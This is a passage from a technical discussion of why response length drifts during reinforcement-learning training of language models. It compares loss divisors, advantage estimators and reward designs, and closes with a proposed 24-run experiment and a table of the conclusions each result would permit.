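Li and colleagues stopped most of the drift by applying a threshold to the corrected score, which turned it into a 0/1 reward. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value, because raising a score already above the threshold did not increase the reward. The correction was still necessary, since responses became 20% shorter within 100 steps when they applied a threshold to the uncorrected score.

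Another run kept the 56% correction but replaced the critic's baseline with GRPO's group-relative advantages. Length rose by 33.4%, almost the same as before, but more than 90% of responses hit the limit by step 150 instead of step 231. Li and colleagues note that dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the length term's share of the advantage. The reward set the direction of the length change, and changing the advantage estimator affected its speed. Measuring only the final length would have missed this difference, because both runs had reached the limit by then.

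No comparable experiment varies the divisor, but the covariance formulas predict the result because they hold for any reward, not only 0 and 1. If reward rises steadily with length and depends on nothing else, its covariance with $T$ is positive and its covariance with $1/T$ is negative, so both divisors lengthen responses. With lengths of 100 and 400 tokens equally likely and a reward of 1 for the longer one, the rate is 0.47 under the sequence mean and 0.30 under a constant of 250. If only one divisor produced growth in such a test, the researcher should check for an error in the code or measurements before drawing conclusions about the loss.

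Mu and colleagues instead rewarded shorter correct responses more than longer ones on problems that DeepScaleR-1.5B, an already trained reasoning model, solved at least 75% of the time. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, average length over four benchmarks fell by 25.8%, compared with 5.6% when they continued training under the same limit without this reward. They chose the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that lost at most one point of validation accuracy, so 25.8% probably overstates the typical effect. The difference is still large enough to make this reward a useful check.

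### Conclusions from combined changes

The complete experiment tests each of two divisors with four rewards, which are correctness, a fair coin flip, a preference for short responses and a preference for long ones. With three runs of each combination, that makes 24 runs. Li and colleagues used 281 GPU-hours for a 300-step run of a 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen critic, so 24 such runs would take about 6,700. A smaller model would need fewer GPU-hours, and runs with the two length-based rewards need only enough steps to show a clear change in length.

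Researchers should either keep advantage standardization fixed throughout or vary it separately in a two-by-two design. The table assumes that evaluation prompts are fixed and that differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Length grows equally under both divisors with the correctness reward and stays level with the coin | The drift is reward-driven, and any effect of the divisor is too small to detect |
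| The divisors differ with the correctness reward but not with the coin | The divisor causes length drift through the relation between reward and length |
| The divisors differ with the coin, but only with several updates per batch | Reusing the batch, most likely through clipping, contributes to the drift |
| The divisors differ with the coin even with one update per batch | The effect does not need an informative reward; noise, uncentred advantages or a separate penalty may explain it |
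| The length-favouring rewards reverse the drift, but the gap between divisors keeps its sign | Both reward and divisor affect length, and the gap does not depend on the direction of the drift |
| The gap between divisors changes sign with the reward | The divisor's effect depends on the reward, so neither divisor lengthens responses in general |
| The length-favouring rewards do not change length under either divisor | The experiment is too insensitive for a missing gap to count as evidence |
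| Wrong responses differ in length overall but not within prompts | The prompts behind the errors differ; the result is no evidence that wrong answers to a given prompt grew |
| The gap disappears when the runs have matched update sizes | The divisor affected length through the size of the updates |
| Two runs differ in both divisor and reward, with no other combinations | Neither cause can be identified |
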